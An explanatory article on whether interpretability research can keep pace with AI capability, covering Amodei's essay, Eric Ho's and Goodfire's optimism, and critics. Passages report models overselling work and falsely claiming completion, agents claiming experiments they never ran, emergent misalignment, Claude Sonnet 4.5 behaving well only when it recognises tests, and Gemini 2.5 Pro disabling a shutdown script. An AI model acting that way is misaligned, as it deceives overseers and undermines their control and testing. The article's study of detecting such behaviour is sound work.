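# Eric Ho on the urgency of interpretability relative to AI progress

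## April 2025: Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capability

Eric Ho is the chief executive of Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He founded it in June 2024 with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, according to Contrary Research. In 2026, OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with the company, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho claims that people need to understand neural networks before widely deploying superintelligent ones, which would be far more capable than humans, and that they can do so in time.

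Ho takes the idea of a deadline from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI systems, and he thought interpretability was behind. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside and why they produce their outputs.

### Why a network's makers cannot read it

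A video game character says a line because a programmer wrote an instruction for it, but nobody writes such instructions for a neural network. Its developers choose a general design, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs improve. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, water and trellis but has little control over where each branch grows. The developers can print out every number in the finished network, but they can't tell from the numbers why it produced one word rather than another.

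Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations. The smallest working part of a network is a neuron, which combines the numbers it receives and outputs another number. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its activations. Researchers at first hoped each neuron would represent one recognisable thing, and in image-recognition models some did. Some neurons detected wheels, and a car-detecting neuron responded to wheels below the body of a car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons like these, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

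Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The activations of 1,000 neurons define a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and the hypothesis treats each concept as a direction in that space. Only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be almost perpendicular. A network that uses almost perpendicular directions can store many extra concepts, with little interference between them as long as few come up at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so looking at one neuron reveals little. Ho's colleague Nick Cammarata disputes the hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which attributes the tangles in the early image models to more ordinary and mostly fixable faults.

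If superposition is right, the job is to recover the directions. The tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Write x for the activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder approximates them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is zero or a positive number giving the strength of that direction for the input at hand. The list is longer than x has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty that grows with the size of the f's. The error term favours accuracy and the penalty favours leaving most of the f's at zero. The hope is that each direction that survives this squeeze is a feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept. Nothing in the formula guarantees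 that, and researchers have to check it afterwards.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any word or word fragment, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Turning a feature up or down changed what the model wrote. Anthropic used this to make "Golden Gate Claude", a version that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

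No one can read through 34 million features by hand, so researchers use another AI model for much of the labelling. In this approach, called automated interpretability, the labelling model describes what the passages that activate a feature have in common, and a model can then score how well further passages fit the description.

Amodei used the Sonnet result to show how little anyone knew about the concepts inside a model. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, at most about 3% of the billion or more concepts that Amodei thought even a small model might contain. The true share was probably lower, because about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words). That leaves roughly 12 million live features, or a little over 1% of a billion. The billion is a guess, and Templeton's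 team had no estimate of the total. They noticed that Sonnet could list every London borough while their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them, and they thought that extracting every feature with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

In October 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton was judging the workings of top models as a whole, while Amodei was counting concepts in one of them, so the drop from 3% to 0.01% doesn't show that understanding has declined.

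### From Dallas to Austin

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need more than a list of concepts. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected features or neurons that carry out a step of computation. Amodei's example came from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic had published a month earlier. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

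To find out, the team built a more readable stand-in for Haiku from features and traced which features increased the activity of which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that made "Austin" the likely next word. A memorised shortcut operated alongside this route.

A trace through a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is hard to explain if Haiku was only reciting, because a recited answer has no intermediate Texas step to replace.

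The method gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes.

### Why opacity matters

Amodei starts by claiming that many of the dangers of AI result from its opacity, or are at least harder to deal with because of it. One example is misalignment, where a system acts harmfully in ways its makers never intended. If they don't know what mechanisms training has produced, they can't predict such behaviour well or rule it out. Black-box testing, which judges a model only by its outputs, helps least with deception, because a deceptive model's outputs can't be taken at face value. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but nobody would rely on it.

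The same opacity makes misuse hard to prevent. Companies put filters on their models to stop them from helping with, say, biological weapons, but users find "jailbreaks", tricks that get round the filters. The only way to discover a jailbreak is for someone to try it. Amodei thinks that seeing inside models might let companies block jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model holds. Opacity also keeps models out of mortgage decisions, which lenders are legally required to be able to explain, and firms in other high-stakes fields hold back because they can't put limits on a model's errors.

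None of this shows that interpretability can provide the remedy, and Amodei admits a gap between theory and practical use. His main evidence that the gap can be closed is an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because Amodei doesn't say that the tools were necessary or that teams without them did worse. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would detect lying, power-seeking and other faults in models with high probability, and that would stay independent of training so that a model could not learn to pass it.

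Amodei wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world settings, because no one could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Within days, a critic replied that such evidence was already plentiful and that no one had needed interpretability to find it. The critic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both recent at the time, were well known for exploiting loopholes in their tasks and telling users falsehoods.

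In a footnote to the sentence, Amodei acknowledges that models lie and deceive in experiments that steer their training somewhat artificially, and that in real use they do something that looks vaguely like cheating on a test. But he finds no evidence that dangerous behaviour arises naturally, or that models have a general intent to deceive for the sake of power. So the critic seems right about the main text, which lumps deception together with power-seeking, but the footnote's narrower claim still stands. Redwood Research's later post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based on experience using the models for work, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, claim to have finished when they haven't and commonly cheat on very difficult tasks. This is good evidence of misaligned behaviour, but it likewise doesn't establish the cause, which examining the models' internals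 might settle.

### The dates

The urgency comes from two forecasts. Amodei would "bet strongly" that on its current trajectory, interpretability will yield an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Researchers could trust this method to find what is wrong with even a very advanced model. But AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they do, the world would run them for three to nine years before it could examine them properly. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

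The three-to-nine-year gap is a little less solid than it looks, because it is widened by comparing the early edge of one forecast, "as soon as 2026 or 2027", with the outer limit of another, "within 5 to 10 years". If the MRI worked in 2029 and powerful AI arrived in 2030, neither statement would have been wrong. The dates still support a serious chance that powerful AI comes first, which is enough to make the case for hurrying.

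Anthropic also set a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, the later of the two dates for powerful AI. This goal is less demanding than the MRI, because a tool that detects most problems still misses some, and the goal doesn't mention very advanced AI, which the MRI is supposed to handle. It is also a target that the company set for itself, whereas the 5 to 10 years are a forecast that Amodei would bet on.

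### What Amodei wanted done

Amodei's first proposal was more research. Anthropic was "doubling down" and investing in interpretability start-ups, including Goodfire, as Ho confirmed on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put in more resources and warned that Anthropic meant to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage over them. He also appealed to academics, particularly neuroscientists, because much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources.

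Amodei suggested that governments adopt light transparency rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves while the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require.

Amodei's remaining proposal was to keep advanced chips from China through export controls, which he already favoured on other grounds. He thought the controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on letting interpretability catch up. Even two full years would leave one year of the gap uncovered in the best of the cases above and seven in the worst. The plan also depends on companies agreeing to slow down, and in a footnote Amodei is "quite skeptical" that they would, even within democratic countries, given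 how much money is at stake. Closing the gap therefore depends mostly on faster research. Amodei thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and he expected such evidence to come most probably from interpretability itself.

Amodei argued that even a half-finished science of interpretability would improve the odds, because each advance makes it easier to find faults in a model. This is plausible when researchers do find faults, but interpretability helps much less when they look and find none. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method was very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, and that a search that found no problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

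## Summer 2025: Ho argues that the race can be won

Ho agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with AI capability, and he is more confident about the result. He made his case in a podcast interview that Sequoia Capital released on July 8, 2025, and in an essay that Goodfire published on July 17. In the essay, he calls it "deeply irresponsible" not to understand the most important technology of the time.

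Ho wants interpretability to let engineers see how concepts form inside a network, notice when something goes wrong, trace the fault to its cause and fix it without breaking anything else. Programmers can already do all this with ordinary software. Ho compares current training to giving a tree supercharged fertiliser and letting it grow wild. He would prefer something like bonsai, where the grower prunes and shapes the tree, and he calls this approach intentional design.

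### Ho's stake in the answer

Ho has a financial interest in this conclusion because he founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath. Ho had previously founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that used AI to match people with early-career jobs, where Balsam was the founding engineer. McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

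A much larger round followed on April 17, 2025, led by Menlo Ventures with Anthropic among the other investors, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* says this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, and that Menlo had invested in the earlier seed round through a fund it leads jointly with Anthropic. Goodfire used part of the money to develop Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and adjust a model's internals. Customers would have little reason to buy Ember if interpretability turned out to be impossible or unnecessary.

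These ties also mean that Ho's agreement with Amodei isn't independent. Amodei thanked McGrath for comments on a draft of the April essay, and Ho thanked Chris Olah, who built Anthropic's interpretability group, for comments on his. Both could still be right, and Ho twice described himself as biased on the podcast.

Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked why this work needed a separate company when the big AI developers had their own interpretability teams. Ho replied that those teams mostly study their own employer's models, whereas Goodfire can study and compare language, image and DNA models from many sources. He also thought the field needed a third-party perspective. His argument about breadth is good, but the one about a third-party perspective is weaker for Claude because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire.

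### Why Ho thinks testing outputs is not enough

Suppose an AI system is going to run a power grid. Its operators can test it and study its track record, but Ho thinks they waste evidence if they stop there. A drug company learns from a clinical trial how patients respond to a drug. It can also study what the drug does to molecules and cells, which helps it predict effects the trial didn't cover.

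Roelof Botha, another host, objected that people had made good use of medicines and engines long before they understood the chemistry or physics. Ho answered that builders of steam engines kept enlarging the boilers and raising the pressure, which worked reasonably well, although some of the engines exploded. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, later made engines safer and much better, but Ho admitted that the steam engine had already started the Industrial Revolution by then. The comparison supports the claim that understanding makes a technology safer, but it also shows that an industry can transform the world before that understanding arrives. Engineers could learn from a burst boiler and build another. The case for urgency depends on AI failures being harder to recover from, which the steam engine example doesn't show.

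Ho's first example in the Goodfire essay is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot began to flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. Ho says that black-box testing had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more ordinary failures. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and because trial users liked the new version, it overrode expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI also identified a likely contributor without looking inside the network. It was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

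A simple test for flattery might therefore have caught the problem. Ho knew about the testers' doubts, and his narrower point, that better debugging tools might have helped them turn vague unease into a specific finding, still holds. Black-box tests mostly catch faults someone thought to test for. Ho hopes that "model diffing", which compares a model's internals before and after an update, will find changes nobody was looking for.

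The insecure-code experiment is a better case for him. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with other bad training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

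Wang's team, at OpenAI, then did the kind of before-and-after comparison that Ho recommends. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 or so whose activity had risen most after the bad training. By turning these features up and down, they found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained versions. In some cases the feature's activity signalled misalignment before the team's tests of outputs detected any. But researchers had discovered the phenomenon by reading outputs, and ordinary retraining on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

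### Access, order and scale

Ho's case that the problem is solvable starts from the access researchers have to neural networks. Neuroscientists work hard to get any signal from a single living neuron, while researchers who study a neural network can read all its activations and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows. This access solves the problem of measurement, but researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean. Outsiders lack this access when a developer keeps a model's parameters private, and some public models are too large for most independent researchers to run.

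Ho also argues that researchers who look inside networks keep finding order. His examples include language models that arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Goodfire's own main example is Evo 2, a model built by the nonprofit Arc Institute that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations found features for DNA that codes for proteins, DNA left behind by viruses and the shapes that parts of proteins fold into. Biologists have already mapped these in well-studied genomes, so the researchers could check the features against known answers. Such checks are rarely possible with a chatbot, which makes Evo 2 some of Ho's best evidence.

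The check only works for concepts biologists already have. In the April funding announcement, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. Ho was more careful on the podcast in July, saying the unexplained features might represent new biology or might just be part of how the model computes.

Ho also writes that Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a small independent replication, found the same pattern in a much weaker form. In its best analysis, distances inside the model correlated at 0.50 with evolutionary distances, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap, because Goodfire tested its method on groups of species held back from the fitting, which is normally harder. The replicators,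 who had less than five days and one graphics processor, suspect that their selection of species caused the weaker result. The structure seems to be real, but it is unclear how cleanly it shows up outside Goodfire's own data.

Finding order in a small model would be little help if the methods failed on large ones. Ho argues that researchers can apply sparse autoencoders to a bigger network by using more computing power, because the autoencoders find features without anyone specifying them in advance. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* described two sparse autoencoders for R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They contained features for recognisable behaviours such as backtracking from a failed approach. Goodfire has since applied the technique to a trillion-parameter model, according to its *Interpretability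 infra at frontier scale*.

The technique scales, but R1 behaved in ways that Goodfire had not seen in models without this kind of reasoning. Turning up a feature had no useful effect until R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Turning some features up too far made R1 return to its original behaviour, whereas other models would become increasingly fixated on the concept. Goodfire guessed that R1 in some sense registers its own confusion and corrects for it. If so, attempts to suppress dishonesty in a reasoning model might fail because the model works around them. This complicates Ho's argument because it suggests that more capable models can differ from older ones in kind as well as in size.

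Ho told Sequoia Capital that the field at least has a number to improve, the percentage of a network that its features can reconstruct. But an autoencoder could reproduce every activation perfectly with features that no one can interpret, so the percentage could rise without researchers understanding the network any better.

Ho's remaining reason is that hardly anyone has tried. His "best guess" was that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and he noted that computer vision and language processing had advanced rapidly once they scaled up. A small field probably has easy discoveries left. But computer vision researchers could measure progress by counting how many pictures a program labelled correctly, and interpretability has no equally clear way for a large field to measure its progress.

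### AI that explains AI

Botha asked whether trying to understand models is a Sisyphean task, since they will keep getting more complex. Ho agreed "in some ways", then gave the main argument for his optimism. Goodfire uses automated interpretability to label its features, and the explanations improve as language models improve. AI progress therefore makes models harder to understand but also improves the tools for understanding them.

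*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Nick Cammarata, who later joined Goodfire, with first proposing that GPT-4 should explain neurons. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe what activated each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. To score a description, they used it to simulate the neuron's activity on a text and compared the simulation with the real activity.

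According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, descriptions improved as the explaining model became more capable, which supports Ho, though GPT-4's were still worse than those written by humans. But The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported that the team also found the method worked less well on larger models. Ho mentions only the first trend, and Botha's objection is about the second. The second trend may not hold for current methods, because the study is old and dealt with single neurons, which are harder to describe than features.

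Newer work on features partly supports Ho. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger explainer models wrote better descriptions by almost every measure it used, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the benefit of a larger explainer model tended to level off.

The scores can also mislead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" was too broad but still got a high score. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of 50 automatic explanations, in which 38% failed in some way.

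Even if the explanations do keep improving, Ho's argument shows only that understanding speeds up. To catch up, it has to grow faster than the amount there is to understand. Suppose that researchers have explained a share s₀ of what happens inside the best models. If the amount explained grows by a factor g each year and the amount there is to explain grows by a factor h, the share after t years is

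s₀ × (g/h)ᵗ

If the share explained starts at 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and both the amount explained and the total double every year, the share stays at 1% even though researchers keep learning more. If the amount explained triples every year while the total doubles, the share reaches 100% after a little over eleven years. Reaching 100% in three years would require the amount explained to grow more than ninefold every year. Ho gives no estimate of either rate. Better models help interpretability researchers, but they also help the people who build the next models, so there is no obvious reason to assume that the amount explained grows faster than the total.

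Safety may not require full understanding, since a reliable way to detect deception would be valuable even if most of a network remained obscure. Ho's answer to a different question, later in the interview, is a better reply to Botha. He expects that success may require a new account of the basic units of a network's computation, "almost like discovering truths about the universe", rather than a complete list of features and circuits. Such a theory would apply to networks of any size, as thermodynamics applies to boilers of any size, so researchers wouldn't have to start again with each larger model. But a model that labels features more accurately won't necessarily produce such a theory. AI systems would have to do original research, or help people do it.

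Ho's essay says that Goodfire was already using AI agents in its research, with promising results. In October 2025, Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* described where such agents performed well and where they "still fall short". A talk titled *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* described agents that claimed to have run experiments that did not appear in their code. The speaker argued that automation won't advance the field unless researchers can also automate the checking, and that they don't yet have the tools to do so.

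In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. This supports Ho's case, because the explainer would improve automatically along with the model it explains. The result is less reassuring if the goal is to find out whether that model is deceptive.

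### "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out"

The podcast ended with a round of quick predictions. Ho joked at the start that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong he had been. Huang's last question was whether, and in what year, people would confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network. Ho said "hold me to this" and named 2028.

This is better read as a sincere hope with a loosely chosen date, although Huang's introduction to the episode turned it into a bold prediction that researchers would "fully decode neural nets by 2028". Ho added that he thought the field was close, but the essay that appeared nine days later gives no year and describes the timeline as uncertain. It also states that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

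Ho also acknowledged that the existing maps of neural networks were partial and that the technique behind them had "all sorts of flaws". Goodfire had released a demonstration in which users painted concepts such as a dragon's wings onto chosen parts of an image, but this changed one picture at a time. The bonsai comparison depends on precise edits that produce a new, usable model with no unintended side effects, and Ho said that the company had not yet managed these.

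Taken at face value, Ho's date of 2028 is far more ambitious than Amodei's forecast of an "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. Amodei's MRI would only have to find what is wrong with a model, whereas Ho spoke of figuring out everything. But 2028 is later than 2026 or 2027, Amodei's earliest dates for powerful AI. Ho's deadline is the wide deployment of such systems, so if they arrived that early, he could meet it only if their developers held them back for a year or two. His essay asks for more investment and talent for interpretability but doesn't ask anyone to wait.

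## May 2025 to mid-2026: doubts about full understanding, and Goodfire's move into training

In May 2025, two months before Ho named 2028, Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that researchers would probably never understand neural networks well enough to guarantee that a superintelligent one was safe. Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, used to think that the field offered a realistic path to such guarantees. He agrees with Amodei that testers can't trust a deceptive model's outputs, but argues that people who distrust black-box testing for this reason don't judge interpretability as strictly.

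Interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, for example by uncovering a hidden goal. But if researchers look for deception and find none, they may have missed it. Their tools leave part of the activations unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside more orderly structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the orderly part but can't be sure, and doesn't know whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule it out. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools.

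One commenter replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run the part they understood and leave out the rest. Another answered that existing explanations covered roughly 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed. Nanda thought that even such figures could overstate how well the methods work. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction uses the exact strength of every feature, and those strengths may carry information that the features' labels leave out.

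Nanda still wanted companies to use interpretability, as one imperfect safeguard among several. He also made an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he felt unable to predict. Ho's optimism depends heavily on help from such systems, so the two disagree more about what humans can do without it than about AI-driven research.

### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

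Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team had already tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. They announced the results in March 2025. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

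The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to put dangerous-looking text into capital letters. They expected the autoencoder to do well on these tests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

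Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples properly. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

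The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless training set contained questions, which a probe could have used to separate the sets without detecting harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also catch such problems, and that autoencoders rarely beat ordinary probes across many datasets. "Harmful intent" may be a loose human category that no small set of features should be expected to match, but safety work involves many such categories.

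One of the DeepMind measurements is relevant to Ho's suggestion, made to Sequoia Capital four months later, that the field could track its progress by the percentage of a network its features reconstruct. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The score fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information about harm that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. The percentage could therefore rise while the reconstruction still lacked information a safety team needs.

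In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It now thought this had slowed its progress. Nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant or how low it had to be. The team would instead pick tasks with a measurable result that mattered for safety and use the simplest method that worked.

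Its main example supports Ho's case for looking inside models. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model was better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers found and subtracted a direction in the activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This intervention partly repaired a black-box test that had failed. The researchers did this without fully understanding the model, and sparse autoencoders gave no better results than the simpler method.

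In another case DeepMind explained a model's behaviour without needing to examine its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and saw that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

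Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, would cut back further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop.

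This is a good argument against listing every part of a network, but it doesn't rule out the kind of theory Ho hopes for. Thermodynamics, Ho's own comparison, also ignores individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after the Sonnet 4.5 case, which came later that year. Chris Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives earlier examples of practical benefits, such as a record-setting 2013 image classifier whose designers improved it by studying what networks responded to.

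Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal of full understanding in a personal opinion piece, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows programmers they were wrong about things they had never thought to check. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a fix nobody understands could stop working without warning.

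Gao's evidence comes from small models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have very few connections. To test a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and check that the model can still do the task. In 2022, the best-known circuit in an ordinary language model had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. The new circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often fully understand one of them in a day.

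These are real advances, but they are still far from the goal Ho set a date for. Gao hoped to reach "an interpretable GPT-1" as a milestone, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. Gao also wrote that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone had devised. It is therefore hard to say how much of a network researchers have explained, since the answer can be most of it or none of it depending on the measure.

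A critic in the comments doubted that the goal was coherent. The critic argued that answering one question about a model with certainty requires understanding the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could undermine the answer. The critic then asked how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if a good but uncertain answer is enough. Gao's best reply is probably the practical one, that some researchers should commit heavily to the ambitious programme in case it succeeds. DeepMind's team agrees that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research.

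### Goodfire starts to shape what models learn

Goodfire continued its basic research but put more of its effort into changing models. On February 5, 2026, it announced a $150 million funding round, led by the investment firm B Capital, that valued it at $1.25 billion. In Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Ho describes interpretability as a way to "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". The company said it was investing more in training because developers mostly feed data to a model and watch the scores without knowing what changes inside it.

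Tom McGrath, Ho's co-founder, set out the plan the same day in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Amodei had compared AI progress to a bus that people can't stop but can steer. McGrath thinks the situation is worse, because people are steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, with a wheel that isn't properly connected and that they turn only once every few hours. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the training recipe and train again, but they can barely influence what the model learns during training.

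Intentional design, which in Ho's 2025 essay was mostly an aspiration, is McGrath's answer. Suppose the training data contains maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model will get better at maths and will also start talking like a pirate. To see this coming, Goodfire measures how strongly a text pushes on each feature of a sparse autoencoder. At each word or word fragment t, the training procedure computes a gradient g(t), which describes how small changes in the activations would affect the model's error. The push on feature i is

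(1/T) × Σₜ fᵢ(t) (dᵢ · g(t))

where T is the length of the text, fᵢ(t) is the strength of the feature at that point and dᵢ is its direction. Automated interpretability supplies the labels, so an engineer can see that the text affects features for pirate speech and even for "encouraging and positive language". The engineer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate. In the longer run, McGrath imagines a language model making this choice for every training example according to a written constitution.

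Deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. McGrath calls the general rule "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. He says other algorithms allow this kind of selection, though so far they handle mostly simple behaviours. He admits developers could solve the pirate problem by ordinary means, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the slang.

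The plan gives Goodfire a better measure of progress than Ho's percentage, because better interpretability tools should make training produce the intended results more often. This is close to DeepMind's position, although McGrath still thinks the reach of intentional design depends on how well researchers understand models. Good results wouldn't prove that understanding had improved, though, since a training method can succeed for reasons its inventors don't understand.

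### How Goodfire reduced hallucinations

Goodfire's first large demonstration dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web search to check the claims in long answers to questions about subjects such as law, biology and history. They used the resulting labels to train probes on Gemma's activations to find factual claims and estimate which were false.

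When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma kept, withdrew or corrected it. Other probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for scoring with Gemini and web search.

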